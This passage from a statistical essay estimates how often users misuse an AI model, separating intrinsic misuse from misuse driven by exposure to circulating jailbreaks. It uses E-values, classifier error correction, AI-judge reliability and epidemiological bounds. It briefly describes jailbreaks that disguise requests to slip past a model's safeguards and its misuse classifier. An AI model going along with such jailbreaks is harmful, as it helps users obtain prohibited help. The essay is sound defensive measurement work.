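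VanderWeele and colleagues concede this, but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They imagine two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. The difference between those limits may look minor, but their E-values are 1.24 and 1.49, and a hidden factor of the weaker strength is much easier to believe in. This is a reasonable defence of using the E-value to present a result, but it does not make the result any stronger.

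A more serious complaint is that researchers report E-values mechanically. Blum and colleagues examined 87 articles that used them. Only 34 named a specific factor that might have confounded the result, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) acknowledges these problems. Kaufman (2020), commenting on the same survey, calls the E-value a "dumbed down" sensitivity analysis.

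VanderWeele and Mathur reply that researchers who don't use E-values often do nothing about unmeasured confounding. Of 69 comparison articles from the same journals, 52 did not discuss it. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers also report an E-value for the confidence interval, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-value with the strength of factors they have measured. They suspect that researchers leave out small E-values, and want journals to require some kind of sensitivity analysis.

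Some papers still use E-values carelessly. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) gives an E-value of 1.96 for its estimate and 2.18 for the lower confidence limit. The second value cannot be the larger one, because the lower limit is closer to 1 and takes less confounding to explain away. The paper also compares these E-values with the share of variation that age and body mass index explain, such as 0.108. E-values are on the risk-ratio scale, so this comparison does not show that the result is robust.

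#### Deciding what counts as a large E-value

Critics and defenders of the E-value agree that no single cut-off separates convincing values from unconvincing ones. VanderWeele and colleagues explain that an E-value of 2 may be better evidence in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, because some known risk factors raise the risk of suicide five or even ten times. Misuse is more like suicide in this respect, since users' intent could easily raise the risk of misuse by even more. An E-value of 3.0 for the two AI models is therefore not very reassuring.

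Xiang and colleagues collected four published studies that used E-values. A study of back pain described its results as "moderately robust", with E-values between 1.32 and 1.92. A study of smoking and lung disease considered it "not very plausible" that confounding could explain away its associations, although one of its E-values was only 1.83. Xiang and colleagues also gave the study details to four language models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly but interpreted some of them differently. For the E-value of 1.32, Claude rated confounding "highly likely" to explain the association, while the others answered "possibly". Automating the calculation would not settle how plausible it is that a confounder strong enough to explain away an association exists.

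A small E-value can be a useful warning. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Several observational studies suggested that it protected women against cardiovascular disease. Later randomised trials found that it increased the risk, though some controversy remains. A hidden factor whose odds ratio with the therapy was only 1.13 would have been enough to explain the apparent protection. If B's misuse rate were 1.1 times A's, the E-value would be 1.4, and the company would have little reason to think B was the worse model.

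#### Reviews of practice in 2025 and 2026

*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues, 2025) is a review by an American Statistical Association working group with members from drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration. The group notes that the E-value is simple and does not require a particular statistical model of the hidden factor, but warns that such methods can be conservative and that choosing a threshold takes expert judgement.

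Baitairian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the marginal sensitivity model. They say its use is limited partly because the strength of confounding is hard to choose. Most papers either don't apply the available methods for estimating that strength or use the simplest ones, which are flawed. Their review compares several methods, including benchmarks from measured factors, randomised trials and negative controls.

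The benchmark that VanderWeele and Mathur recommend could mislead an AI company. Suppose the strongest factor in its records is account age, with new accounts 1.3 times as common on B and twice as likely to misuse either model. The bounding factor for account age is 2.6/2.3 = 1.13, far below 1.8. The company might conclude that hidden exposure would have to be implausibly strong to reach 1.8. But seeing jailbreak prompts is much more closely connected with misuse than account age is, so there is no reason to expect the two confounders to be similarly strong.

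*Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Peña, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require choosing *a*. The researcher specifies only the highest and lowest outcome rates in any group defined by the hidden factors. If an AI company assumed that these were 1% and 0, the true ratio between B and A could be anywhere from 0.16 to 11.8. Peña's intervals always include 1, because without a limit on how much the two groups differ, hidden factors could explain the whole gap. The company therefore has fewer quantities to choose but may be unable to tell which model is worse.

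*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the E-value. This probability would be easier to interpret than a threshold, but the company would first have to assign a probability to each strength of confounding. With so little evidence about exposure, the result would depend mostly on those assigned probabilities.

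### Why an E-value does not reveal either model's intrinsic rate

The E-value depends only on the ratio of the two misuse rates, so it is 3.0 for rates of 0.1% and 0.18% and also for rates of 10% and 18%.

Even when the company knows both misuse rates, the E-value doesn't show how much of the misuse would occur among unexposed users. If the exposed share and the rate ratio are the same for both models, the misuse rate among unexposed users, r0, is 1.8 times as high for B as for A. The E-value is 3.0 whether r0 is close to each model's overall misuse rate or far below it.

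The E-value does not even show which model has the higher r0. Here is an invented example in which the misuse rates are again 0.1% and 0.18%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share, π | 20% | 20% |
| Rate among the unexposed, r0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Rate among the exposed, r1 | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| Misuse rate, p | 0.10% | 0.18% |

B is easier to misuse than A, since both models' users have the same exposure. The difference comes entirely from how B responds to exposed users, perhaps because it resists jailbreaks less well. The two models have the same misuse rate among unexposed users, so the 1.8 is not a ratio of intrinsic rates and doesn't show that B is worse at refusing plain requests.

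Ding and VanderWeele also give limits for the absolute difference between two groups. In the earlier case where the bounding factor was at most 1.43, B's users would misuse A at a rate of at most 0.1% × 1.43 = 0.143%. Moving all of B's users to A would therefore prevent at least 370 of their 1,800 cases of misuse. The company could use this figure to decide whether to withdraw B, but the figure applies to users with their current exposure. To bound r0 for either model, the company would still need the exposed share itself and a limit on the rate ratio, as it would for a single model.

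## Errors in detecting misuse

The bounds on the rate without exposure were calculated as if the misuse rate p were known, but a company has to estimate it. A company with a million accounts will usually use an automatic classifier, often a language model instructed to judge whether a conversation breaks the rules. Such a classifier misses some misuse and flags some harmless accounts.

### Correcting the flagged share

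Let F be the share of accounts that the classifier flags. The detection rate d is the share of misusing accounts that it flags, and the false positive rate h is the share of harmless accounts that it flags. Misusing accounts are a share p of the total, so

F = dp + h(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (F − h) / (d − h)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

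Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier flags 0.5% of 1,000,000 accounts and has a detection rate of 80%. The table shows the result for three false positive rates.

| False positive rate, h | Misuse rate, p | Real misuse among the 5,000 flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.25% | about 2,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.13% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is right about at least 99.5% of harmless accounts in every row, yet p could be 0.25% or zero. An error in the detection rate affects p much less than an error in the false positive rate. The detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 40% to raise p from 0.13% to 0.25%, but the false positive rate would have to fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

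If h is larger than F, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments are similar. It sets the result to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs, which is the classifier's false positive rate, based on 3 errors in 94 examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. The false positive rate for one catalogue rested on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

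Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If n is the number of accounts the classifier has scanned, and humans have labelled m0 harmless and m1 misusing accounts to measure its errors, the variance of the estimated p is roughly

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)²h(1 − h)/m0 + p²d(1 − d)/m1] / (d − h)²

When misuse is rare, (1 − p)² is almost 1 and p² is about one in a million, so nearly all the uncertainty in p comes from the false positive rate. In the middle row of the table, measuring the detection rate on 100 misusing accounts leaves p uncertain by about ±0.01 percentage points, while measuring the false positive rate on 10,000 harmless accounts leaves p uncertain by ±0.16 points, which is more than p itself.

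The correction can leave a wide range of plausible rates even when the outcome is common. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used it to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements, allowing for uncertainty in both error rates. The corrected share for Grok 4.1 Fast was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 100%.

A company can avoid measuring h by having people review a random sample of the flagged accounts. If they check 500 and find real misuse in 20%, then about 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged accounts are misusing the model. Dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives 1,250 misusing accounts, or p = 0.125%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 500, p is between about 0.10% and 0.15%, a much narrower range than the company could get by using the 10,000 harmless accounts to measure h.

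But this still requires knowing the detection rate, and reviewing flagged accounts does not show what the classifier missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in AI agents that carry out transactions. On one dataset, the judge flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct.

### A correction from 250 reviewed texts

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) corrected a classifier's labels by reviewing a sample of them. They had a small language model look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. After correction, the figure was 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

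The researchers split the logs into 3,850 segments, reviewed 250 of them, and calculated how often each of the model's labels was wrong and what the right label would have been. They then ran 10,000 simulations that applied these error rates to all the segments. For substance misuse, the reviewers rejected or downgraded 18 of the 34 segments that the model had labelled as strong evidence. The model often mistook a single instance of drug use for a longer-term problem, or confused alcohol with drugs.

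A correction can also raise a rate. Reviewers upgraded many segments that the model had labelled as uncertain, which raised the share of logs with strong evidence of mental ill health from 12.1% to 17.1%.

The force's records could not replace this review. Control room staff had marked 34 logs as involving drugs, but the model found no evidence of substance misuse in 11 of them. The researchers read some of the logs where the marks and the model disagreed, and often found nothing in the text that matched the marks. An AI company that measured its classifier against its list of banned accounts could have the same problem.

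Relins and Birks's method would be harder to apply to misuse, because misuse is much rarer than mental ill health. Their reviewers found signs of mental ill health in 5 of the 131 segments that the model had cleared, which gave them some idea of how much it missed. An AI company that reviewed 131 unflagged accounts would probably find no misuse. Finding none would still be compatible with misuse in as many as 2% of unflagged accounts, which is about 20 times a misuse rate of 0.1%.

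### Asking the same AI judge ten times

Human review is expensive, so a company might instead use a language model to classify each account several times and estimate its error rate from the disagreements. A standard statistical method for this, the latent class model, needs no human labels. It assumes that repeated ratings of an account are independent given the account's true status.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this assumption on 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Humans had already judged whether each answer matched. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. The questions came from two sets, so there were 42 settings, each a combination of model, prompt and question set.

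The standard method's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a model accepts, excluded the human-labelled value in all 42 settings. The method also underestimated the models' total error rate every time. A model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again in the same way, and the standard method treats this consistency as accuracy.

If the correlation between two ratings of the same item is t, then N ratings carry as much information as

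N / (1 + (N − 1)t)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten ratings are worth 1.22 independent ratings, and no number of ratings is worth more than 1.25. On the set of questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Zhang and Martinez found that ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

The paper also proposes a version of the method that allows for the correlation. On that set of questions, its intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-labelled value in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times as wide, averaging 53 percentage points. On the harder set, the intervals contained the human-labelled value in only 57% of settings. Most of the failures there involved models that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The method cannot detect this problem without human labels.

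Where the models could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, human labels for five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated overall share of right answers from 29 percentage points to 3. The researchers chose these items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers, so randomly chosen items would have reduced the error less. If an AI company's misuse rate were 0.1%, an error of 3 points would still be 30 times that rate.

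The human labels also need to be independent of the AI judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed labellers the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them.

### Reviewing only suspicious accounts

Many companies would review only the accounts that look suspicious, so they would have no direct evidence about the rest. Health authorities had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they tested mainly people who had symptoms or known contact with an infected person.

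Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked out what such tests implied about the whole population. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested 0.5% of its people, and 19.5% of those tests were positive. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always right but that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected. So at most 19.5% + 40% × 80.5% = 51.7% of the people tested had been infected.

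This alone barely narrows the possible infection rate for the population, because anywhere from none to all of the untested 99.5% could have been infected. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, which they call testing monotonicity. The assumption is plausible because people usually needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. With it, the upper limit for everyone in Illinois is 51.7%. The lower limit, 0.1%, applies if no untested person was infected and only 10% of the negative results were wrong.

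Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that if up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit can never fall below 40%, even if every test in the state is negative. He instead assumes that the test detects between 70% and 95% of infections among the people tested. This implies that at most 19.5% / 70% = 27.9% of the people tested in Illinois were infected, which becomes the upper limit for the population. The table compares the two methods for 6 April.

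| Place | Share tested | Positive among those tested | Manski and Molinari's bounds | Stoye's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

By 24 April, Stoye's bounds on the share of Italians infected were 0.3% to 16.9%, while the earlier method gave 0.6% to 47.1%. The difference mattered to the debate then over whether COVID-19 was as mild as flu. If 47.1% had been infected, only 0.10% of infected people had died, close to the figure for flu, but if at most 16.9% had been infected, at least 0.26% of them had died.

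Stoye narrows the bounds further by limiting what he calls selectivity, the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. This ratio resembles Rosenbaum's Γ. A selectivity of at least 1 gives the bounds above. The upper limit for Italy on 24 April falls from 16.9% to 9.4% if selectivity is at least 2, and to 5.1% if it is at least 5.

Other researchers obtained narrower ranges by assuming more. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that 6.5 million Americans had been infected by 18 April 2020, compared with 721,245 confirmed cases. It attributes 86% of the gap to incomplete testing and 14% to test errors. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* models how people came to be tested, and warns policymakers that accounting for uncertainty about that model would widen its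 intervals.

#### The same bounds for misuse

Suppose the invented company reviews the 5,000 accounts that its classifier flagged and finds that 1,000 are misusing the model. We assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. The misuse rate is at least 0.1%. It is at most 20% if unflagged accounts misuse the model no more often than flagged ones. That assumption is very plausible, but this upper limit is too high to be useful.

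The company can do better by limiting selectivity, which here compares how likely misusing and harmless accounts are to come under review.

| Selectivity, at least | Upper limit on p | Share of misusing accounts under review at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.125% | 80% |

A selectivity of 5 made Stoye's bounds for Italy fairly narrow, but the company needs one in the hundreds. A good classifier could plausibly reach that, since a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.4% give a selectivity of about 1,000. However, the company cannot confirm such a figure from the flagged accounts alone.

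Manski and Molinari recommend random testing, and the company can do the equivalent by reviewing some unflagged accounts at random. Suppose it reviews 1% of them, about 10,000 accounts, and finds three that are misusing the model. Each represents 100 accounts, so the estimate rises from 1,000 misusing accounts to 1,300, or 0.13%. Even after allowing for chance in such a small count, p is between about 0.11% and 0.19%.

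*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Each day the system draws a random sample of what users viewed, giving risky and widely seen content a higher chance of selection. Because these chances are known, the system can weight the results to represent all views. A language model labels the sample, so the labels still contain errors. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential.

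### Detection that differs by exposure

The correction for p uses a single detection rate, but the classifier may catch misuse by exposed and unexposed users at different rates. A jailbreak that disguises a request to get it past the model's safeguards may also hide it from the classifier.

Let d0 be the detection rate for misuse by unexposed users and d1 the rate for exposed users. If the false positive rate is the same for both groups, then

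F − h = (1 − π)r0(d0 − h) + πr1(d1 − h)

In possibility A from the first section, 20% of the 1,000,000 accounts are exposed, r0 is 0.08%, and unexposed users have 640 misusing accounts while exposed users have 360. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of the misuse by unexposed users but only 10% of the misuse by exposed users, and that h is 0.4%. It then catches 512 of the unexposed users' misusing accounts and 36 of the exposed users'. Adding the 3,996 false positives brings F to 0.4544%.

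The correction gives the right p if the company uses the average detection rate over all its misuse, 54.8%. But the company may have measured the detection rate on misuse it already knew about, which tends to be easy to catch. If it uses a rate of 80%, the correction gives a p of 0.068%, which is below r0 even though exposed users misuse the model more often than the others. A company that relied on the earlier result that r0 is at most p when ρ is at least 1 would therefore set its upper limit on r0 too low.

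The company can still calculate an upper limit that holds. If the classifier flags exposed users' misuse at least as often as it flags harmless accounts, the last term in the equation cannot be negative. Dropping it gives

r0 ≤ (F − h) / ((1 − π)(d0 − h))

When misuse is rare, h must be very small compared with d0, so the denominator is almost exactly (1 − π)d0. In the example, the limit is 0.0544% / (0.8 × 0.796) = 0.085%, just above the true 0.08%. If the company knows only an upper limit on π and a lower limit on d0, it can use those instead.

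The limit can be much less precise if the classifier is better at detecting exposed users than unexposed ones, which could happen if it detects widely circulated jailbreak texts but misses plain requests. With detection rates of 40% for unexposed users and 90% for exposed users, and everything else unchanged, the limit is 0.18%, more than twice the true r0.

Unequal detection also distorts the rate ratio. In the first example, suppose the company learns the exposure history of every misusing account it has caught. Exposed users hold only 36 of these 548 accounts (7%), but they hold 36% of all misusing accounts. They would appear to misuse the model about a quarter as often as other users, although their actual rate is 2.25 times as high. The company could conclude that exposure protects against misuse. If it then combined this ratio with the correct p, it would estimate r0 at 0.117%, which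 is too high instead of too low.

Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring an AI judge's errors on one model's answers and using them to correct the results for another. On a set of biology questions, the gap between the judge's detection rate and its false positive rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. With a shared correction, the better model could appear clearly worse. In simulations, when this gap differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

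## Ways to narrow the bounds

A company can narrow the bounds on the intrinsic misuse rate by collecting evidence about users' prior exposure to harmful prompts. It could search its account histories, survey some of its users, or measure how misuse changes when a jailbreak becomes public. Each method depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

We use one invented service throughout, and assume again that the company detects misuse without error. The service has 1,000,000 accounts, the misuse rate p is 0.1%, the exposed share π is 10% and the rate ratio ρ is 10. Its 100,000 exposed users account for 526 cases of misuse and its 900,000 unexposed users for 474, so the rate among the unexposed, r0, is 0.053%. The company knows only p. If it assumes ρ is at least 1, it can conclude that r0 is between 0 and 0.1%.

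### Searching account histories

The company can exclude every account whose history contains a known jailbreak text and measure misuse among those that look clean. Drug-safety researchers do something similar in a new-user design, which studies only people who are starting a drug. They search each patient's records over a look-back window, such as the previous two years, and count anyone with no prescription for the drug in that period as a new user.

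Suppose the company's search catches 40% of exposed users. The clean group then contains all 900,000 unexposed users and the 60,000 exposed users whom the search missed. Together they have 790 cases, a rate of 0.082%. If s is the share of exposed users that the search catches, then

clean-account rate = ((1 − π)r0 + (1 − s)πr1) / (1 − sπ)

| Share of exposed users caught, s | Exposed users left in the clean group | Clean-account rate |
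|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.100% |
| 40% | 60,000 | 0.082% |
| 80% | 20,000 | 0.063% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 0.055% |

The clean-account rate is an upper limit on r0 if the missed users misuse the model at least as often as unexposed users do. At 40%, it is a tighter limit than p but still more than one and a half times the true r0.

In practice, look-back windows can miss a great deal of earlier exposure. In *Short look-back periods in pharmacoepidemiologic studies of new users*, Riis, Johansen and colleagues (2015) measured this error using Denmark's prescription register, which began in 1995. The 763,357 children they studied were all born between 1995 and 2006, so their prescription histories were practically complete. This let the researchers count how many children only appeared to be new users of a drug between 2007 and 2011.

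| Look-back window | Apparent new users of antibiotics | Ratio to true new users | Same ratio for asthma drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 470,819 | 4.75 | 2.53 |
| 2 years | 233,667 | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| 5 years | 131,848 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Full history | 99,211 | 1 | 1 |

With a two-year window, 58% of the apparent new users of antibiotics had taken them before. The error was largest among the oldest children, who had the most time to take antibiotics before the window opened. Riis and colleagues say that excluding children with an earlier diagnosis of a relevant illness can reduce the error considerably, but the reduction in their own data is small. At two years, the exclusion lowers the ratio from 2.36 to 2.25 for antibiotics and from 1.48 to 1.43 for asthma drugs.

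How long a lookback window needs to be depends on how often people leave a trace. In Canadian health records, *The impact of lookback windows on the prevalence and incidence* found that three years were enough to identify at least 80% of existing diabetes cases, but liver disease and osteoarthritis took nine years. A one-month window will catch a user who pastes in jailbreaks every week, but any window may miss someone who read one on a forum last year. No window can cover the time before the account opened.

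The company should also use the same window for every account. If it always searches all its records, it will catch more exposed users as those records grow, and the clean-account rate will drift down even if users' behaviour stays the same. With a fixed window, the trend in the rate may be more reliable than its level. Riis and colleagues cite a study of diabetes drugs in which the window strongly affected the estimated number of users but not the trend over time.

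### Surveying a sample of users

The company could instead measure exposure more carefully in a small validation sample, for example by asking users what they have read or asking their permission to examine their history with other chatbots. Suppose it concludes that π is between 8% and 12% and ρ is between 5 and 15. The formula then puts r0 between 0.1% / (1 + 0.12 × 14) = 0.037% and 0.1% / (1 + 0.08 × 4) = 0.076%.

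A random sample of users can supply only the first of these ranges. About 900 people are enough to place π between 8% and 12%, but only about one of them will have misused the model that month, which leaves ρ unknown. The company should therefore also survey users whom it has caught misusing the model. Let x be the share of misusing accounts whose users have prior exposure. The other misusing accounts make up (1 − x)p of all accounts, and unexposed users hold (1 − π) of all accounts, so

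r0 = (1 − x)p / (1 − π)

This formula doesn't need ρ. In the invented service, x is 52.6%. A survey of 200 misusing accounts would place x between about 46% and 60%, and r0 between 0.044% and 0.062%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from x, since raising π from 8% to 12% changes r0 by less than 5%.

The main weakness is that users may not report their exposure honestly, and those whom the company has caught have the most to hide. If half the exposed users in both samples deny their exposure, x appears to be 26% and π appears to be 5%, which makes the estimate of r0 0.078%, nearly 50% too high. The company has no equivalent of the blood tests that reveal HIV drugs, so it would have to rely on anonymity or on histories that users agree to share. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

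Analysts can also use a validation sample to correct the clean-account rate. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) does this for flu vaccination among older people in Finland. The national register listed 51% of people in their seventies as vaccinated, but a survey found 64%, so the register had recorded about 80% of vaccinations. The correction raised the vaccine's estimated reduction in flu risk from 20% to 24%.

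The same correction works for the invented service if the exposed users the search missed behave like those it found. The search finds exposure in 4% of accounts. If a survey shows that the true share is 10%, the company can calculate that 60,000 exposed users remain in the clean group, subtract their expected cases, and get the correct r0 of 0.053%.

Baum and colleagues assume that the register is no more likely to miss people who later catch flu than people who don't. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for misuse, because users reveal their exposure by trying jailbreaks. Suppose the 40,000 exposed users in the company's records account for 400 of the 526 cases, and the 60,000 missed users for only 126. The clean group then has 600 cases. The correction applies the recorded users' 1% misuse rate to the missed users, which attributes all 600 cases to them. The company would then conclude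 that the unexposed users have no cases and that r0 is zero.

### Negative controls

Even a perfect survey of exposure would not give θ, the misuse rate if nobody had been exposed. The company would also have to know how much more inclined exposed users were than other users to misuse the model before they were exposed. Epidemiologists look for such hidden differences with negative controls, comparisons where the true effect must be zero.

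*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people had 0.82 times the risk of a hospital stay for flu, even after the flu season had ended, and 0.83 times the risk of one for an injury. A flu vaccine can't prevent injuries, so the researchers concluded that people who got vaccinated were already different, probably because they took more care of their health.

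Injury is a negative control outcome, which the exposure cannot affect. Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, which cannot affect the outcome. For example, researchers who study whether a mother's smoking in pregnancy harms her child check whether the father's smoking has a similar association with the child's health. If it does, something about the family may explain both associations.

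For misuse, a jailbreak that no longer works could serve as a negative control exposure. Reading it can't help anyone misuse the current model, but the people who look for it may resemble those who look for working ones. Suppose that users whose only trace of exposure is such a dead jailbreak misuse the model 6 times as often as unexposed users, while exposed users in general do so 10 times as often. The factor of 6 would then be an estimate of k, the measure of confounding from the section on bounds, and exposure itself would multiply misuse by only 10/6 = 1.7. The counterfactual rate would be

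θ = r0(1 + π(k − 1)) = 0.053% × 1.5 = 0.079%

Exposure would then account for 21% of misuse instead of the 47% that a comparison of p with r0 suggests.

According to Shi and colleagues, the control must have no effect of its own, share the hidden factor, and not be too rare. They stress that data alone cannot confirm the first two requirements. People who have read a jailbreak that no longer works have probably read working ones as well, so the factor of 6 would include some of the real effect, and the company would overestimate θ. But people who still paste in a jailbreak long after it stopped working may be less determined than most exposed users, in which case the company would underestimate θ.

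A company comparing models A and B could use each new user's first message as a negative control outcome, much as Zeng and colleagues used harassment, because the model has not yet replied and so cannot have influenced it. If B's new users ask for prohibited help in their first message 1.5 times as often as A's, hidden differences between the users must be strong enough to produce that gap, unless people write differently to a model they have chosen.

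Baitairian and colleagues turn this idea into a lower limit on confounding strength by starting from no hidden confounding and raising the assumed strength until it could explain the difference in the negative control. In simulations with a true strength of 8, the typical result was 1.5 when the control was weakly related to the hidden factors, 4 when moderately related and 8.5 when strongly related. A low result therefore doesn't rule out strong confounding, and the estimated limit can exceed the true strength. A control also misses hidden factors it doesn't share, such as an aversion to vaccines, which affects who gets a flu vaccine but not who gets injured.

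### Proxies for intent

A company cannot record intent, but it may be able to record something associated with it. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) shows how such a proxy can tighten bounds. In its invented example, belonging to a minority affects both who gets a treatment and who survives, but the law forbids storing who belongs to it. The proxy is whether someone sought help for unrelated illnesses in the past year, which researchers do know. 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority did so.

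By Peña's numbers, survival is 33.9 percentage points higher among treated than untreated people. Comparing people with the same proxy value reduces the difference to 33.2 points, but the true effect is 30 points. The proxy thus removes less than a fifth of the error.

We can apply the same adjustment to the intent example from the definitions section, where r0 was 0.021% and θ was 0.05%. The proxy is whether the model had refused a prohibited request from the user before they came across any jailbreak. The company averages the misuse rates of unexposed users with and without such a refusal, weighting each rate by that group's share of all users. If 50% of users who intend misuse and 1% of the others have an earlier refusal, the adjusted rate is 0.023%. If those figures are 80% and 0.1%, the adjusted rate is 0.039%.

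Both results lie between r0 and θ, so they are valid lower bounds on θ. Peña's paper gives the conditions for this, which here are that people who intend misuse are more likely both to have been exposed and to misuse the model, and that the proxy depends only on intent. An earlier refusal would violate the second condition if it taught users how to word later requests. The calculation also requires knowing who has been exposed, so the company could do it only within a validation sample.

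### When a harmful prompt becomes public

When exposure rises suddenly, the company can compare misuse before and after. This happened with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which people can publicly ask to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users then asked it to undress women and children, and anyone could see the results. According to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, Grok made more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

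This fourteenfold increase does not measure the effect of exposure. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reports that X launched a one-click image editing feature in late December, so misuse became easier at about the time it became visible. Traffic on X also reached a record, which suggests more people were using the site. The totals count all images rather than accounts that misused Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes an analysis of 20,000 of these images, about 65% of which were sexualised.

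A comparison group helps separate the effect of an event from other changes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined what happened on a section of the online forum 4chan after the US passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against fake sexual images of real people. In that section, 86.1% of sampled posts asked for such images. The study compared it with a synthetic control, a mix of other forums weighted to resemble the section's earlier activity. After the law passed, the section had on average about 3,300 more posts than the control. This gap was larger than for any other forum tested, but with only ten forums the p-value was 0.1, the smallest the method could have produced.

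For an AI company, the comparison group could be another model on which the new jailbreak doesn't work. Suppose misuse of the vulnerable model rises from 0.10% to 0.14% after the jailbreak appears, while misuse of the other model rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. If the two rates would otherwise have changed equally, the jailbreak added 0.03 percentage points. Without it, the vulnerable model's rate would have been 0.11%, which becomes the new upper limit on θ if exposure never lowers misuse.

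The company still doesn't learn θ, because users knew older jailbreaks before this one appeared. Its estimate would also be too high if people switched to the vulnerable model after hearing about the jailbreak, and too low if the company fixed the weakness within days.

### Randomly assigning a safeguard

The company can avoid such complications by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts. As in the vaccine trials, both halves then contain about the same share of exposed users and of people who intend misuse. If 0.07% of accounts with the safeguard and 0.10% of accounts without it misuse the model that month, the company can attribute the difference to the safeguard.

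This result does not determine r0. Exposed users may behave like other users, with r0 at 0.10% and the safeguard stopping 30% of misuse across the whole population. Alternatively, ρ may be 10 and r0 0.053%, with the safeguard stopping misuse only by exposed users.

A very specific safeguard is more informative. If it blocks only exact copies of known jailbreak texts, nearly all the misuse it prevents must come from exposed users. The remaining 0.07% then includes all the misuse by unexposed users. Unexposed users hold 90% of accounts, so r0 is at most 0.07% / 0.9 = 0.078%. This limit fails if the safeguard also blocks some plain requests, as it might if the company broadened the filter to catch reworded copies.

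To measure the effect of exposure directly, the company would have to show working jailbreaks to a random group of users, which would cause some of the misuse it wants to prevent.

### How bans lower the misuse rate

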